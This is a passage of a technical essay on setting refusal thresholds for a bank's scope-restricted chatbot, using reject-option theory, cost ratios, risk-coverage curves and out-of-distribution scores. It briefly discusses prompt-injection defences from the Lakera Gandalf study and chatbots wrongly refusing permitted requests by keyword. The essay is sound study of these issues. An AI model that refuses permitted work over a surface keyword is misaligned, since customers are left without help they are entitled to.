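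There is less evidence on how users react to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of queries and replies. Replies that gave general information but left out the risky details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People's reasons for asking made little difference to how they judged the replies.

Some of these findings also apply to scope refusals. The Virgin Money chatbot seems to have made the same mistake as the models that failed XSTest, by reacting to a word and missing the request. Users' preference for partial help also supports answering whatever part of a message is in scope. The percentages do not apply, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause mistakes, while a bank's customers mostly ask about cards and balances. Model makers can also train against safety over-refusal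 in general, but they cannot train against errors in a scope rule that one bank has just written. The benchmark by Lei and colleagues is closer to the bank's problem, since it tests single-purpose assistants.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the security company Lakera, tested the same defences on two sets of legitimate prompts: a random sample of 1,000 general chat prompts, and 60 prompts that the researchers wrote to trigger the defences by mistake. For most defences, the share of prompts that got through differed greatly between the two sets. The bank should therefore estimate its false-refusal rate on a random sample of its own traffic, and keep a separate set of difficult messages for finding faults.

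Counting refusals can also miss harm to the answers that users do receive. When Pfister and colleagues added a strong defensive system prompt, the model gave noticeably shorter answers, with altered content, even when it did not refuse. A weaker prompt had a smaller effect. Shorter answers are not always worse, so the bank would need people to compare answers with and without the restriction.

### Security and utility in one objective

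*Gandalf the Red* combines the interests of the deployer and its legitimate users in a single quantity to maximise:

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R

Here Q is security, R is usefulness to legitimate users, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the deployer chooses. Blocking everything gives perfect security and no usefulness. Pfister and colleagues suggest measuring Q as the share of attackers who never succeed and R as the share of legitimate users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

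Wrong refusals look more serious when measured per session than per message. If the bank's gate wrongly refuses 5% of in-scope messages, and its errors are independent, a customer who sends five in-scope messages has a 23% chance of at least one wrong refusal.

Each message in the bank's example stands alone, so if the bank counts every out-of-scope message as an attack, Q = 1 − L and R = 1 − F, where L is the leakage rate and F is the false-refusal rate. The daily cost is 4 × 1,000 × L + 1 × 9,000 × F, or 4,000L + 9,000F. Minimising this cost is the same as maximising V with λ = 9,000 ÷ 13,000, or about 0.69. λ therefore depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the costs. If the bank chose λ = 0.5 because it sounded neutral, it would be treating a leak as nine times as bad as a wrong refusal.

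The weight λ affects the design of a defence as well as its strictness. Pfister and colleagues tried every way of combining three checks. For some values of λ, the best rule fell between blocking a message when any check flagged it and blocking it only when all three did.

The objective has two weaknesses when applied to a scope gate. It divides people into attackers and legitimate users, so it doesn't account for someone who innocently asks a bank for a soup recipe. The study also treats every successful attack as equally severe, although it suggests that deployers could weight attacks by harm and likelihood. The bank could do this by replacing L with a separate leakage rate for each kind of leak. A later section covers users who deliberately try to get around the gate.

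### Estimating the cost ratio

The bank can start by estimating costs in dollars. If a call to its staff costs $5 and half of all wrongly refused customers call, a wrong refusal costs $2.50 on average, and a leak, at four times as much, costs $10. The computing for a leaked answer costs about 2 cents, so nearly all of the $10 must come from embarrassment and from rare, expensive cases. If embarrassment were negligible and an expensive case cost $800, roughly the award in *Moffatt*, one leak in 80 would have to lead to such a case. At 60 leaks a day, that is about 270 payouts a year. If the bank's complaints records show only three, either each case costs far more than $800 or a leak costs less than four times as much as a wrong refusal.

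This method underestimates the cost of wrong refusals, because the $2.50 includes nothing for the customer's time or for the half who give up. The bank could correct this by surveying refused customers, or by adding the amount it would pay to avoid losing one.

The bank can also ask people how many extra customers they would turn away to prevent one leak. A manager may be able to answer this even if she cannot put a monetary value on a leak. Her answer will probably depend on whether she imagines the assistant writing a poem or answering a question about a drug dose, so the bank should ask about each kind of leak separately. It should also ask the staff who handle complaints, because a compliance department sees the leaks but seldom meets the customers the assistant refused.

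If a regulator forbids an assistant to give a certain kind of advice, the deployer must comply, however inconvenient the refusals are. Other rules protect customers from being refused and left without help. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 businesses in the state must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back. New York City has proposed requiring a simple way to reach a person, according to Davy's *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (2026). Rules like these reduce the harm to refused customers but raise costs for the deployer, which has to pay for the staff.

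The $800 and one-in-80 figures are guesses, and a precise ratio built on guesses can make a decision seem better supported than it is.

But a deployer that refuses to state a ratio still implies one when it chooses a setting. A bank that prefers the middle setting to the loose one accepts 360 more wrong refusals to prevent 140 leaks, so it is treating a leak as at least 2.6 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If it also rejects the strict setting, which would add 450 wrong refusals to prevent 40 more leaks, it is treating a leak as at most 11.25 times as bad. Limiting error rates also implies a ratio, because someone has to decide whether to allow 5% or 10%.

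That reply does not improve the guesses, but it shows how accurate they need to be. The middle of these three settings has the lowest cost for any ratio between 2.6 and 11.25, so the bank does not need to decide whether a leak costs 4 units or 8. It would need better evidence if its estimates ranged from 1 to 20.

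## How the reject option turns costs into a threshold

With a cost of 1 unit for a wrong refusal and 4 for a leak, the bank can work out when its gate should refuse a message. Suppose the gate gives each message a probability p of being out of scope, and assume for now that p is correct. If the assistant answers, it leaks with probability p, so answering costs 4p on average. If it refuses, it turns away a proper banking question with probability 1 − p, so refusing costs 1 − p on average. Refusing has the lower average cost when 1 − p is less than 4p, which happens when p is above 0.2.

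With this threshold, the gate refuses even a message that is 75% likely to be a banking question, because a leak costs 4 and a wrong refusal costs 1. If five messages each have a p of exactly 0.2, on average one of them is out of scope. Answering all five then causes one leak and refusing all five causes four wrong refusals, so both choices have an expected cost of 4. If p is any higher, refusing has the lower expected cost.

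In general, if a wrong refusal costs a and a leak costs b, the gate should refuse when

p > a ÷ (a + b)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so $2.50 and $10 give the same threshold as 1 and 4. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that a leak costs (1 − t) ÷ t times as much as a wrong refusal. Refusing above a calibrated probability of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. Raising the threshold to 0.7 implies that a leak is less than half as bad as a wrong refusal, which is probably not what a bank wants.

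The threshold also depends on what would leak. In the illustrative mixture from the previous section, a leaked poem cost 0.5 units, unqualified advice 15 and harmful content 220. If a message is either a banking question or a request for a poem, the gate should refuse when p is above 0.67. The threshold falls to 0.06 if the alternative is advice, and to about 0.0045 if it is harmful content. When a message could be any of these, the gate can multiply the probability of each kind of leak by its cost, add the results, and refuse if the total is greater than the probability that the message is in scope.

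### Chow's rule

The rule is a variant of one that C. K. Chow developed for character recognition, where leaving a smudged letter unread may be better than guessing it. Chow gave the classifier a reject option, which lets it name no class. The classifier names the most probable class unless the chance that this class is wrong is greater than the penalty for declining. The usual reference is Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, but Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, trace the rule to a paper Chow published in 1957.

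Chow's classifier incurs the same cost every time it declines, whereas the bank incurs a cost only when the message it refused was in scope. This changes the threshold. If the bank sent every refused message to its staff at a cost of 1 unit each, the gate should refuse when 4p > 1, or p > 0.25. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) uses costs of this kind. A ticket costs 0 if the software sends it to the right queue, 1 if a person sorts it, and 5 if the software sends it to the wrong queue. The software should therefore route a ticket only if it is at least 80% sure of the queue.

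*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses rewards instead of costs for an agent that turns questions about patients into database queries. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one scores −λ, and withholding an answer to an answerable question scores 0. The agent should therefore answer when the probability that it is correct is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). If λ is 4, the threshold is 0.8. This matches the bank's rule of answering when a message is at least 80% likely to be in scope, because losing 1 unit by refusing a proper question is the same as failing to earn 1 by answering it.

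If the probabilities are correct, the deployer can also work out how many errors a threshold will cause. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.22 lets through another 100 messages. Each has a p of about 0.21, so the bank knows that about 21 of them are leaks without labelling any. Chow could add up the errors from small steps like this one to calculate the error rate at any threshold from rejection rates alone.

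### The cost of the three settings

The bank's strict, middle and loose settings can now be compared by their total daily cost. The last three columns give that cost when a leak costs 1, 4 or 20 units:

| Setting | Wrong refusals | Leaks | Leak costs 1 | Leak costs 4 | Leak costs 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 900 | 20 | 920 | 980 | **1,300** |
| Middle | 450 | 60 | 510 | **690** | 1,650 |
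| Loose | 90 | 200 | **290** | 890 | 4,090 |
| No gate | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

At a leak cost of 4, the middle setting has the lowest daily cost, 690 units. With the same gate and traffic, the bank should use the loose setting if a leak is no worse than a wrong refusal, and the strict one if a leak is 20 times as bad.

The settings are thresholds on a score that need not be a probability, but they lead to the same decisions as the rule for p. To see why, sort a day's messages by which settings refuse them:

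| Messages | Number | Out of scope | Share out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refused at every setting | 890 | 800 | 90% |
| Refused at middle and strict | 500 | 140 | 28% |
| Refused only at strict | 490 | 40 | 8% |
| Never refused | 8,120 | 20 | 0.2% |

When a leak costs 4, the gate should refuse messages that are more than 20% likely to be out of scope. The middle setting does this by refusing the 28% group but not the 8% group. When a leak costs 1, the threshold rises to 50%, and the gate should refuse only the 90% group. When a leak costs 20, the threshold falls to 1/21, or just under 5%, and the gate should refuse the 8% group too. These percentages are group averages, so some messages in the 28% group may be less than 20% likely to be out of scope. The best threshold could therefore be a little above or below the middle setting, and the bank would have to test more settings to find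 it.

### Selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

Selective risk is the average loss among answered requests. If each leak counts as a loss of 1, it equals the share of answers that are leaks. At the middle setting, 60 of the bank's 8,610 answers are leaks, so the selective risk is 0.7%, far below the leakage rate of 6%.

Selective risk takes no account of wrong refusals, and a gate could keep it near zero by refusing almost everything. Researchers therefore plot it against the answer rate, and the result is called the risk-coverage curve. The bank's curve passes through these points:

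| Setting | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | 81.2% | 0.25% |
| Middle | 86.1% | 0.70% |
| Loose | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| No gate | 100% | 10% |

The area under this curve, or AURC, summarises it in one number. It is easiest to work out for a handful of messages. Put five messages in order of refusal score, lowest first, and let the gate answer one, then two, and so on:

| Messages answered | The message just added | Leaks so far | Selective risk |
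|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | In scope | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | In scope | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Out of scope | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | In scope | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Out of scope | 2 | 2/5 |

The area is the average of the last column, about 0.20, and a lower area is better. Selective risk fell from 1/3 to 1/4 when the gate answered the fourth message, so the curve does not always rise.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that AURC gives too much weight to errors the system was most confident about. If the first out-of-scope message in the table moved up two places, so that it had the lowest score of the five, the area would rise from 0.20 to 0.50. Traub and colleagues propose a new area, AUGRC, which divides the number of errors by all the cases, including those the system declined. AUGRC for the five messages is 0.16, and the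 same move raises it to 0.24. In tests of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets.

### Why an area does not choose a threshold

The bank can't use any of these areas to choose a setting, because an area contains no information about costs. The bank's gate has one risk-coverage curve and one ROC curve, and so one area under each, but its best setting was loose, middle or strict depending on the cost of a leak. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, describe AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the answer rate at random, with every rate equally likely. No bank would pick it that way, because most of those rates are below 80%, where the gate would turn away more than a tenth of proper banking questions.

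The area under the ROC curve can also favour the wrong gate. Suppose a supplier offers the bank a rival gate. At false-refusal rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the bank's own gate has leakage rates of 20%, 6% and 2%, and the rival has 21%, 8% and 0%. If straight lines join the points, the area is 0.978 for the bank's gate and 0.986 for the rival. But with a leak cost of 4, the bank's gate costs 690 units a day and the rival costs 770, each at its best threshold. The rival leaks less only at strict settings, which the bank has no reason to use at that leak cost. If a leak cost 20, the bank should switch, because the rival would cost 900 units a day and the bank's gate would cost 1,300.

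*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, reports a similar conflict between two ways of scoring one predictor's output. In one test, the gap between the top two candidates did better over the whole curve, while the raw score did better by 8.2 percentage points at a 10% operating point, although that difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. The study also shows that AUGRC must rank two scores from the same predictor in the same order as the area under the ROC curve does, so it adds no independent evidence. This also applies to two scope gates on the same traffic.

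Areas are still useful to researchers who want to compare scoring methods without knowing who will use them. Traub and colleagues draw this distinction and recommend judging a deployed system at its chosen threshold.

### Limits in place of costs

A deployer that cannot put a figure on its costs can state a limit and optimise something else within it. There are several ways to do this:

| What the bank states | What it then looks for | Best of the three settings |
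|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of answers may be leaks | The highest answer rate | Middle (86.1%) |
| The gate must answer at least 90% of messages | The lowest selective risk | Loose (2.2%) |
| The gate may refuse at most 5% of in-scope messages | The lowest leakage rate | Middle (6%) |

In Franc and colleagues' terms, the form with a risk limit is the bounded-improvement model, and the form with an answer-rate limit is the bounded-abstention model. Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, call the second the bounded-coverage model. The last row is the Neyman-Pearson form, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who fixed the rate of one kind of error and minimised the other. The bank could instead fix the leakage rate and minimise false refusals.

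Limits on selective risk and on the answer rate can go wrong if the deployer ignores the share of messages that are out of scope. At the bank that share is one in ten, so an assistant with no gate at all would meet a 10% limit on selective risk. A minimum answer rate of 95% would be worse, because the gate could refuse only 500 messages a day, and even a perfect gate would have to let through the other 500 of the 1,000 that are out of scope. The Neyman-Pearson form avoids both problems because it calculates one error rate over in-scope messages and the other over out-of-scope messages.

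Franc and colleagues prove that the cost-based, bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models share one optimal rule. The system should answer a request when the expected loss of answering is below some threshold, refuse when it is above, and toss a weighted coin when the two are equal. At the bank, this loss is proportional to p, so the rule becomes a threshold on p in all three models. The Neyman-Pearson form also leads to a threshold on p, because its optimal rule refuses messages that are much more common among out-of-scope requests than among in-scope ones, and those messages have a high p.

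The coin matters only when many requests have the same score. Suppose the 500 messages in the bank's 28% group all had identical scores, and the bank wanted at most 1% of its answers to be leaks. Refusing the whole group gives a selective risk of 0.7%, which is lower than the bank requires, and answering it all gives 2.2%. If the gate answers a random 19% of the group, the risk is 1% and the assistant answers about 97 more messages a day than if it refused them all. Customters might reasonably object to having chance decide whether they get an answer, but the bank would rarely need to randomize if its scores were finely graded.

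The bank can calculate the threshold directly from costs, but only if the score is a correct probability. If it sets a limit on refusals instead, Shekhar and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the traffic, so the bank has to estimate it from data. The same is true of the other limits. With any of these limits, only the order of the scores matters, so a gate that used squared probabilities would work just as well. For an answer-rate limit, the bank doesn't need labels, because it only has to count how many messages the gate refuses.

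Geifman and El-Yaniv turned the risk-limited form into a procedure for neural networks that are already trained. The user sets a target error rate and how confident they want to be of meeting it. The procedure sorts labelled examples by the network's confidence, then searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. At each step it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for chance variation in the sample. One image classifier had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything. With the procedure, it could guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence, while still answering 79% of test images. On a harder task with 100 classes, guaranteeing at most 2% meant answering only 21%. The procedure limits errors among the answers given, and Geifman and El-Yaniv left control of the false-positive and false-negative rates to later work. The sections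 on conformal limits return to guarantees of this kind.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tried to set the threshold without using costs or limits. Their method accepts a threshold only if the classifier would have got no more than about half of the rejected cases right. Among the thresholds that pass, it picks the one whose answers are most accurate. All three of the bank's settings would pass this test, even the strict one, where 900 of the 1,880 refused messages are in scope. The method would choose the strict setting because it has the lowest selective risk, even though it costs 980 units a day and the middle setting costs 690. The strict setting passes because the test pools all refused messages, so the 890 easy refusals make up for a group in which only 8% were out of scope.

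### Testing the case for a cost-based threshold

The argument for refusing above 0.2 has four premises:

1. The bank knows how bad a leak is compared with a wrong refusal.
2. The cost of a day's errors is the sum of their separate costs.
3. The gate's probabilities are correct.
4. Future traffic will resemble the traffic behind those probabilities.

If all four premises are true, no other way of using the same probabilities has a lower expected cost. The threshold follows from the premises by arithmetic, so anyone who disagrees with it has to reject at least one of them.

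Nobody knows the costs exactly, and the best threshold depends heavily on them. Gupta repeated the ticket experiment with 16 combinations of costs, and the best thresholds on held-out data ranged from 0.22 to 0.88. For the bank, though, a rough estimate is enough, because the middle setting is best for any cost ratio from 2.6 to 11.25. If the bank thinks a leak is equally likely to cost 1, 4 or 20, it can use the average of 8.3, since total cost rises linearly with the cost of a leak. The middle setting then costs 950 units a day, the strict one 1,067 and the loose one 1,757. *Partial VOROS* (2025) describes a measure for choosing a classifier when costs are known only as a range, and then sets a separate threshold for each value in the range. Separate thresholds help only if the deployer learns the true cost before deciding, for example when leaks become more damaging in the week of a scandal.

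The premise that costs add up is weaker. If half of all wrongly refused customers phone the bank, the middle setting produces 225 calls a day and the strict one 450. If staff can take only 300 extra calls, each wrong refusal beyond that point also makes other customers wait, so it costs more than 1 unit. The cost of each leak can also fall or rise as leaks accumulate. Once a newspaper has printed the assistant's first rude poem, the next hundred may do little damage, whereas a regulator might ignore one piece of bad advice and act on twenty. The bank can deal with a known bottleneck by setting a limit, such as 300 calls a day, and minimising cost within it. *Partial VOROS* takes a similar approach for alert systems, with one limit on how many alerts staff can handle and another on how many may be false.

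Inaccurate confidence scores raised the average cost in Gupta's experiment. Given the costs of each outcome, the software should have routed a ticket when its confidence was at least 0.80. But for a simple logistic regression classifier, the best threshold on held-out data was 0.60, which gave an average cost of 0.472 on the test tickets, compared with 0.556 at 0.80. The classifier was underconfident. Gupta's figures imply that it was right about 73% of the time when its stated confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 85% of the time when it was between 0.6 and 0.7. A stated confidence of about 0.60 therefore meant roughly an 80% chance of being right, and Chow's rule would have worked if the stated confidence had been accurate. With the same costs, the best of the five thresholds tested for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, was 0.90.

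The bank can respond by correcting the probabilities (covered in a later section) or by trying many thresholds on labelled messages and keeping the one with the lowest cost, as Gupta did. Trying thresholds works for any score, but the labelled messages must contain the usual mixture of traffic. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The bank might use one threshold for messages that look like card questions and another for those that look like mortgage questions, if it has enough labelled examples of each.

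The argument also assumes that something applies the threshold. A deployer might write it into the system prompt, telling the model to refuse any request with more than a 20% chance of being out of scope. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this type of instruction for factual questions on 12 versions of small open models. The prompt told the model to answer only if its chance of being correct was above a stated threshold. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered the abstention rate, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt told them the probability that their answer was correct.

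Larger models may do better. Moon cites an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that always abstained. The bank can avoid the problem by having ordinary code compare p with 0.2, since raising the threshold can then never increase refusals.

A change in traffic can change the best threshold even if the gate still distinguishes the two kinds of message equally well. Suppose a viral post triples the bank's out-of-scope messages to 3,000 a day, while in-scope messages stay at 9,000. The middle setting now costs 1,170 units a day and the strict one 1,140, so the bank should become slightly stricter. At the middle setting, the selective risk rises from 0.7% to 2.1%, which exceeds a 1% limit, but the false-refusal rate stays at 5%.

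In this case, the threshold of 0.2 is still correct, but the probabilities are wrong. Messages with a p of 0.1 used to include one out-of-scope message for every nine in scope. They now include three for every nine, so their p should be 0.25, and the gate should refuse them instead of answering. The bank can correct the probabilities if it notices the change and if the new out-of-scope messages are like the old ones.

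It is harder to choose a threshold that will work on new kinds of message. Moon also set an external threshold using questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and applied it to another collection, PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, this method scored worse than simply offering the models the "I abstain" reply. Gupta split the tickets at random, and so could not test whether a threshold chosen on older tickets would work on newer ones.

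## Doubt about scope and doubt about the answer

The threshold of 0.2 in the previous section assumes that answering a banking question costs nothing. But the assistant may get the answer wrong, as Air Canada's chatbot did with bereavement fares. It therefore has two separate reasons to abstain: the request may be out of scope, or the answer may be wrong. Either can occur without the other:

| | The answer would probably be right | The answer would probably be wrong |
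|---|---|---|
| In scope | "How do I activate my new card?" | "Why did my payment fail?", when the assistant cannot see payment records |
| Out of scope | "What is the capital of Peru?" | "Which horse will win the 3.40 at Ascot?" |

The assistant should answer only the question about the card. A gate that relied on the model's confidence would also let through the question about Peru, which any current model can answer correctly with near certainty.

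*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measured this on assistants that answer from a stored collection of texts. For an assistant on COVID-19 vaccines, people rated answers to 150 questions that the collection covered and to 150 from a real attack on a vaccine chatbot by users of the forum 4chan. On five-point scales, average relevance fell from 4.71 for the covered questions to 4.37 for the 4chan ones, while average correctness barely changed, from 4.43 to 4.38. Some questions in the raw 4chan collection were answerable from the stored texts, which may have narrowed both gaps. A second assistant, on substance use, showed a larger fall in relevance (3.03 to 2.31) and again no significant fall in correctness. Because correctness differed so little between the two groups of questions, even a perfect predictor of it would have been a poor guide to which questions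 were in scope.

### The two-score rule

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that faces both kinds of doubt. It should answer message x when

r(x) + (ε2 − ε3) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) < ε1

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the bank |
|---|---|---:|
| r(x) | Expected loss of answering x, if x is in scope | Varies by message |
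| ε1 | Loss from refusing an in-scope message | 1 |
| ε2 | Loss from answering an out-of-scope message | 4 |
| ε3 | Loss from correctly refusing an out-of-scope message | 0 |
| π/(1 − π) | Odds that a message is out of scope, before the gate reads it | 1/9 |
| g(x) | Likelihood ratio: how many times as common x is among out-of-scope messages as among in-scope ones | Varies by message |

The rule comes from comparing the expected losses from answering and refusing. If p is the probability that x is out of scope, the expected loss is (1 − p) × r(x) + p × ε2 from answering and (1 − p) × ε1 + p × ε3 from refusing. Dividing both by 1 − p and rearranging gives the rule, because p/(1 − p) equals the odds of out-of-scope traffic multiplied by g(x).

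The bank's rule is to answer when r + (4/9) × g is below 1. If the answer is certain to be right, r is 0 and the gate should refuse when g is above 2.25. A g of 2.25 corresponds to a p of 0.2, the threshold from the previous section.

Now suppose that a wrong answer to a banking question costs 6 units and the assistant has a 5% chance of giving one. The answer then carries an expected loss of 0.3, and the cutoff for g falls to about 1.6. The less reliable the answer, the less doubt about scope the gate should tolerate:

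| Expected loss of the answer, r | Refuse when g is above | Refuse when p is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.58 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 2% |
| Above 1 | Always refuse | Always refuse |

The formula also separates the mix of traffic from the content of the message. If a viral post tripled the number of out-of-scope messages, as in the earlier example, the bank would only have to update the odds, and the cutoff when the answer is certain would fall from 2.25 to 0.75.

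A deployer can set limits instead of costs. The bank might require the gate to answer at least 95% of in-scope messages and at most 6% of out-of-scope ones, and then choose the gate that gives the fewest wrong answers within those limits. Franc and colleagues prove that the best gate still compares r(x) + μ × g(x) with a threshold, but the bank must now find both the threshold and the weight μ from data.

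Many deployers would find it simpler to run two gates, one that refuses when g is above 2.25 and another that refuses when r is above 1. These gates never refuse a message that the combined rule would answer, but they let through some that it would refuse. For example, a message with a g of 1.8 and an r of 0.3 passes both gates, but the combined rule would refuse it because its combined score is 1.1. The expected loss is 0.92 units from answering it and 0.83 from refusing it, so the mistake is small. The worst case is a message just below both cutoffs, where the expected loss from answering is 0.8 units higher than from refusing. Two gates are therefore a reasonable choice if few messages raise both kinds of doubt.

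### Why answer confidence cannot stand in for scope

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, reached a parallel result for classifiers. Their best rule refuses x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − the classifier's highest class probability) + c_out × g(x) > c_in

Here c_in is the weight on refusing familiar inputs, c_out is the weight on answering unfamiliar ones, and the remaining weight is on mislabelling familiar inputs. If c_out is 0, the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which refuses when the chance of an error is too high. Franc and colleagues' rule also reduces to Chow's when π is 0. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, mislabelling has no weight and the rule depends only on g. With the bank's scope-only costs, for example, 9,000 in-scope messages at 1 unit each and 1,000 out-of-scope messages at 4 units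 each give weights of 9/13 and 4/13, and the cutoff for g is again 2.25.

A classifier can become more confident, rather than less, when a message is of a kind it has never seen. Narasimhan and colleagues show this for a classifier that has learned every class except one and should refuse anything from the missing class. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes it knows, so it divides the missing class's probability among them and becomes more confident than it should be.

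Suppose the bank's classifier knows only card questions and mortgage questions, and two messages arrive with these true probabilities:

| | Card | Mortgage | Out of scope | Classifier's highest probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First message | 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% |
| Second message | 9% | 1% | 90% | 90% |

If the bank refuses whenever the classifier's confidence is below 70%, it refuses the first message and answers the second. Judged on scope alone, both decisions are wrong. The first message is almost certainly a banking question, and only its category is uncertain. The second is probably not a banking question, but if it were, it would be about a card.

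In this setting, the best rule refuses when confidence is *above* a threshold, but that threshold differs from message to message, so the bank can't fix the problem by reversing its gate. If all the known classes are equally likely, the classifier's confidence stays the same however likely the missing class is, so it carries no information about scope.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, argue instead that one likelihood ratio is enough. It compares how common an input is among those the classifier gets right and among those it gets wrong. Both groups can include familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so these don't need to be modeled separately. This works well for the paper's main problem, in which the inputs change but the possible labels do not, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats. It also works for images of unknown classes, since a classifier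 can only mislabel them.

However, a language model can answer an out-of-scope question correctly, so correctly naming the capital of Peru would count as a success. The bank could count every out-of-scope answer as wrong. A single probability of a bad answer would then be enough only if out-of-scope answers did as much harm as wrong answers to in-scope questions, and if every refusal did the same amount of harm, but neither is true for the bank.

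### Tests of one score against two

Franc and colleagues compared the approaches on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. Each input is a single number. Familiar inputs come from three classes centred on −1, 1 and 3, while the unfamiliar ones, a quarter of the total, cluster tightly around 3. At 3 the best classifier is about 91% sure of its label, so the unfamiliar inputs are ones that it labels with confidence. The gate had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones:

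| Score | Error rate on accepted familiar inputs | AUC for telling familiar from unfamiliar |
|---|---:|---:|
| g only | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| r only | Could not meet the limits | 0.76 |
| r + 0.2g | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| r and g, with an adjustable weight | 13.3% | 0.88 |

The adjustable version includes the other three as special cases, so it could not have done worse. The example still shows how large the gain is and why AUC does not reflect it. The first and last rows have the same AUC, but the last has 15% fewer errors.

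The gain was much smaller on real images, where the researchers had to estimate both scores. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data and the similar CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. When the gate accepted 80% of familiar images, the best single score had an error rate of 0.665%. Combining it with the classifier's confidence reduced this to 0.652%, or one fewer error in about 7,700 accepted images. This combination had the lowest error rate in all six of the paper's comparisons, but one single-score method was better at telling handwritten digits from pictures of clothes, with an AUC of 0.985 against 0.976 for the better of the two combinations.

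A poor estimate of g can also make the gate worse. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a version of their rule on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against eight sets of unfamiliar images. It had the best risk-coverage results on five sets but did worse than confidence alone on the other three. They attribute the weak results to scores that were not very good at detecting those images.

### Applying the rule to generated text

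A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, while a language model writes an answer that may be partly right. To use the rule for generated text, the bank has to make several assumptions:

- It can put a cost on any answer to a banking question, including an incomplete one, so that r(x) has a meaning. If the gate acts before the model writes anything, r(x) is an average over all the answers the model might give.
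- A leak has a known average cost, ε2, and the mixture of leaks stays the same.
- The in-scope and out-of-scope examples behind g follow the bank's own rule, not how familiar the text is.

The bank does not need a perfect model. The comparison of costs holds for any assistant, provided that r(x) describes that assistant's own answers.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from in-distribution examples alone (here, banking questions), however many it has. Their remedy is to add an unlabelled sample of real traffic, which the bank already has in its message logs.

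Recent tests on language cover only parts of the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested selective classification on four pairs of text datasets in which the unfamiliar texts closely resembled the familiar ones. These tests are closer to the bank's problem than tests on photographs, but the system still only assigned labels. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that moving to language models is difficult because researchers have not agreed on how to turn the probability of a sequence of words into a score for abstaining, and because small changes to the prompt can have a larger effect than the one under study.

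In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested generated answers, though only short ones from small models. They compared semantic entropy with a probe as ways of estimating whether an answer is wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. The probe predicts correctness from the model's internal representations. On trivia questions, Qwen3 4B often gave the same wrong answer every time, so its entropy was zero. The probe did better for that model (AUC 0.888 against 0.844) but worse for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). Combining the two methods usually helped.

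Both scores estimate r, and neither measures scope. A bank that combined them would better estimate whether the assistant knows the capital of Peru, but would still need g to know that the assistant should not answer. None of these studies tests the full rule on an assistant that writes its own answers, so the case for using it there depends on the comparison of costs and the classifier results.

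### Telling the user which reason applied

A refusal that gives the reason tells the customer whether to look elsewhere or contact the bank's staff.

Some evidence suggests that people also prefer refusals that give a reason. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated a series of 18 replies. When two of the 18 were refusals, adding a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The reasons were a lack of relevant information and conflicting information, so the study supports explaining doubt about the answer. It did not test refusals based on scope.

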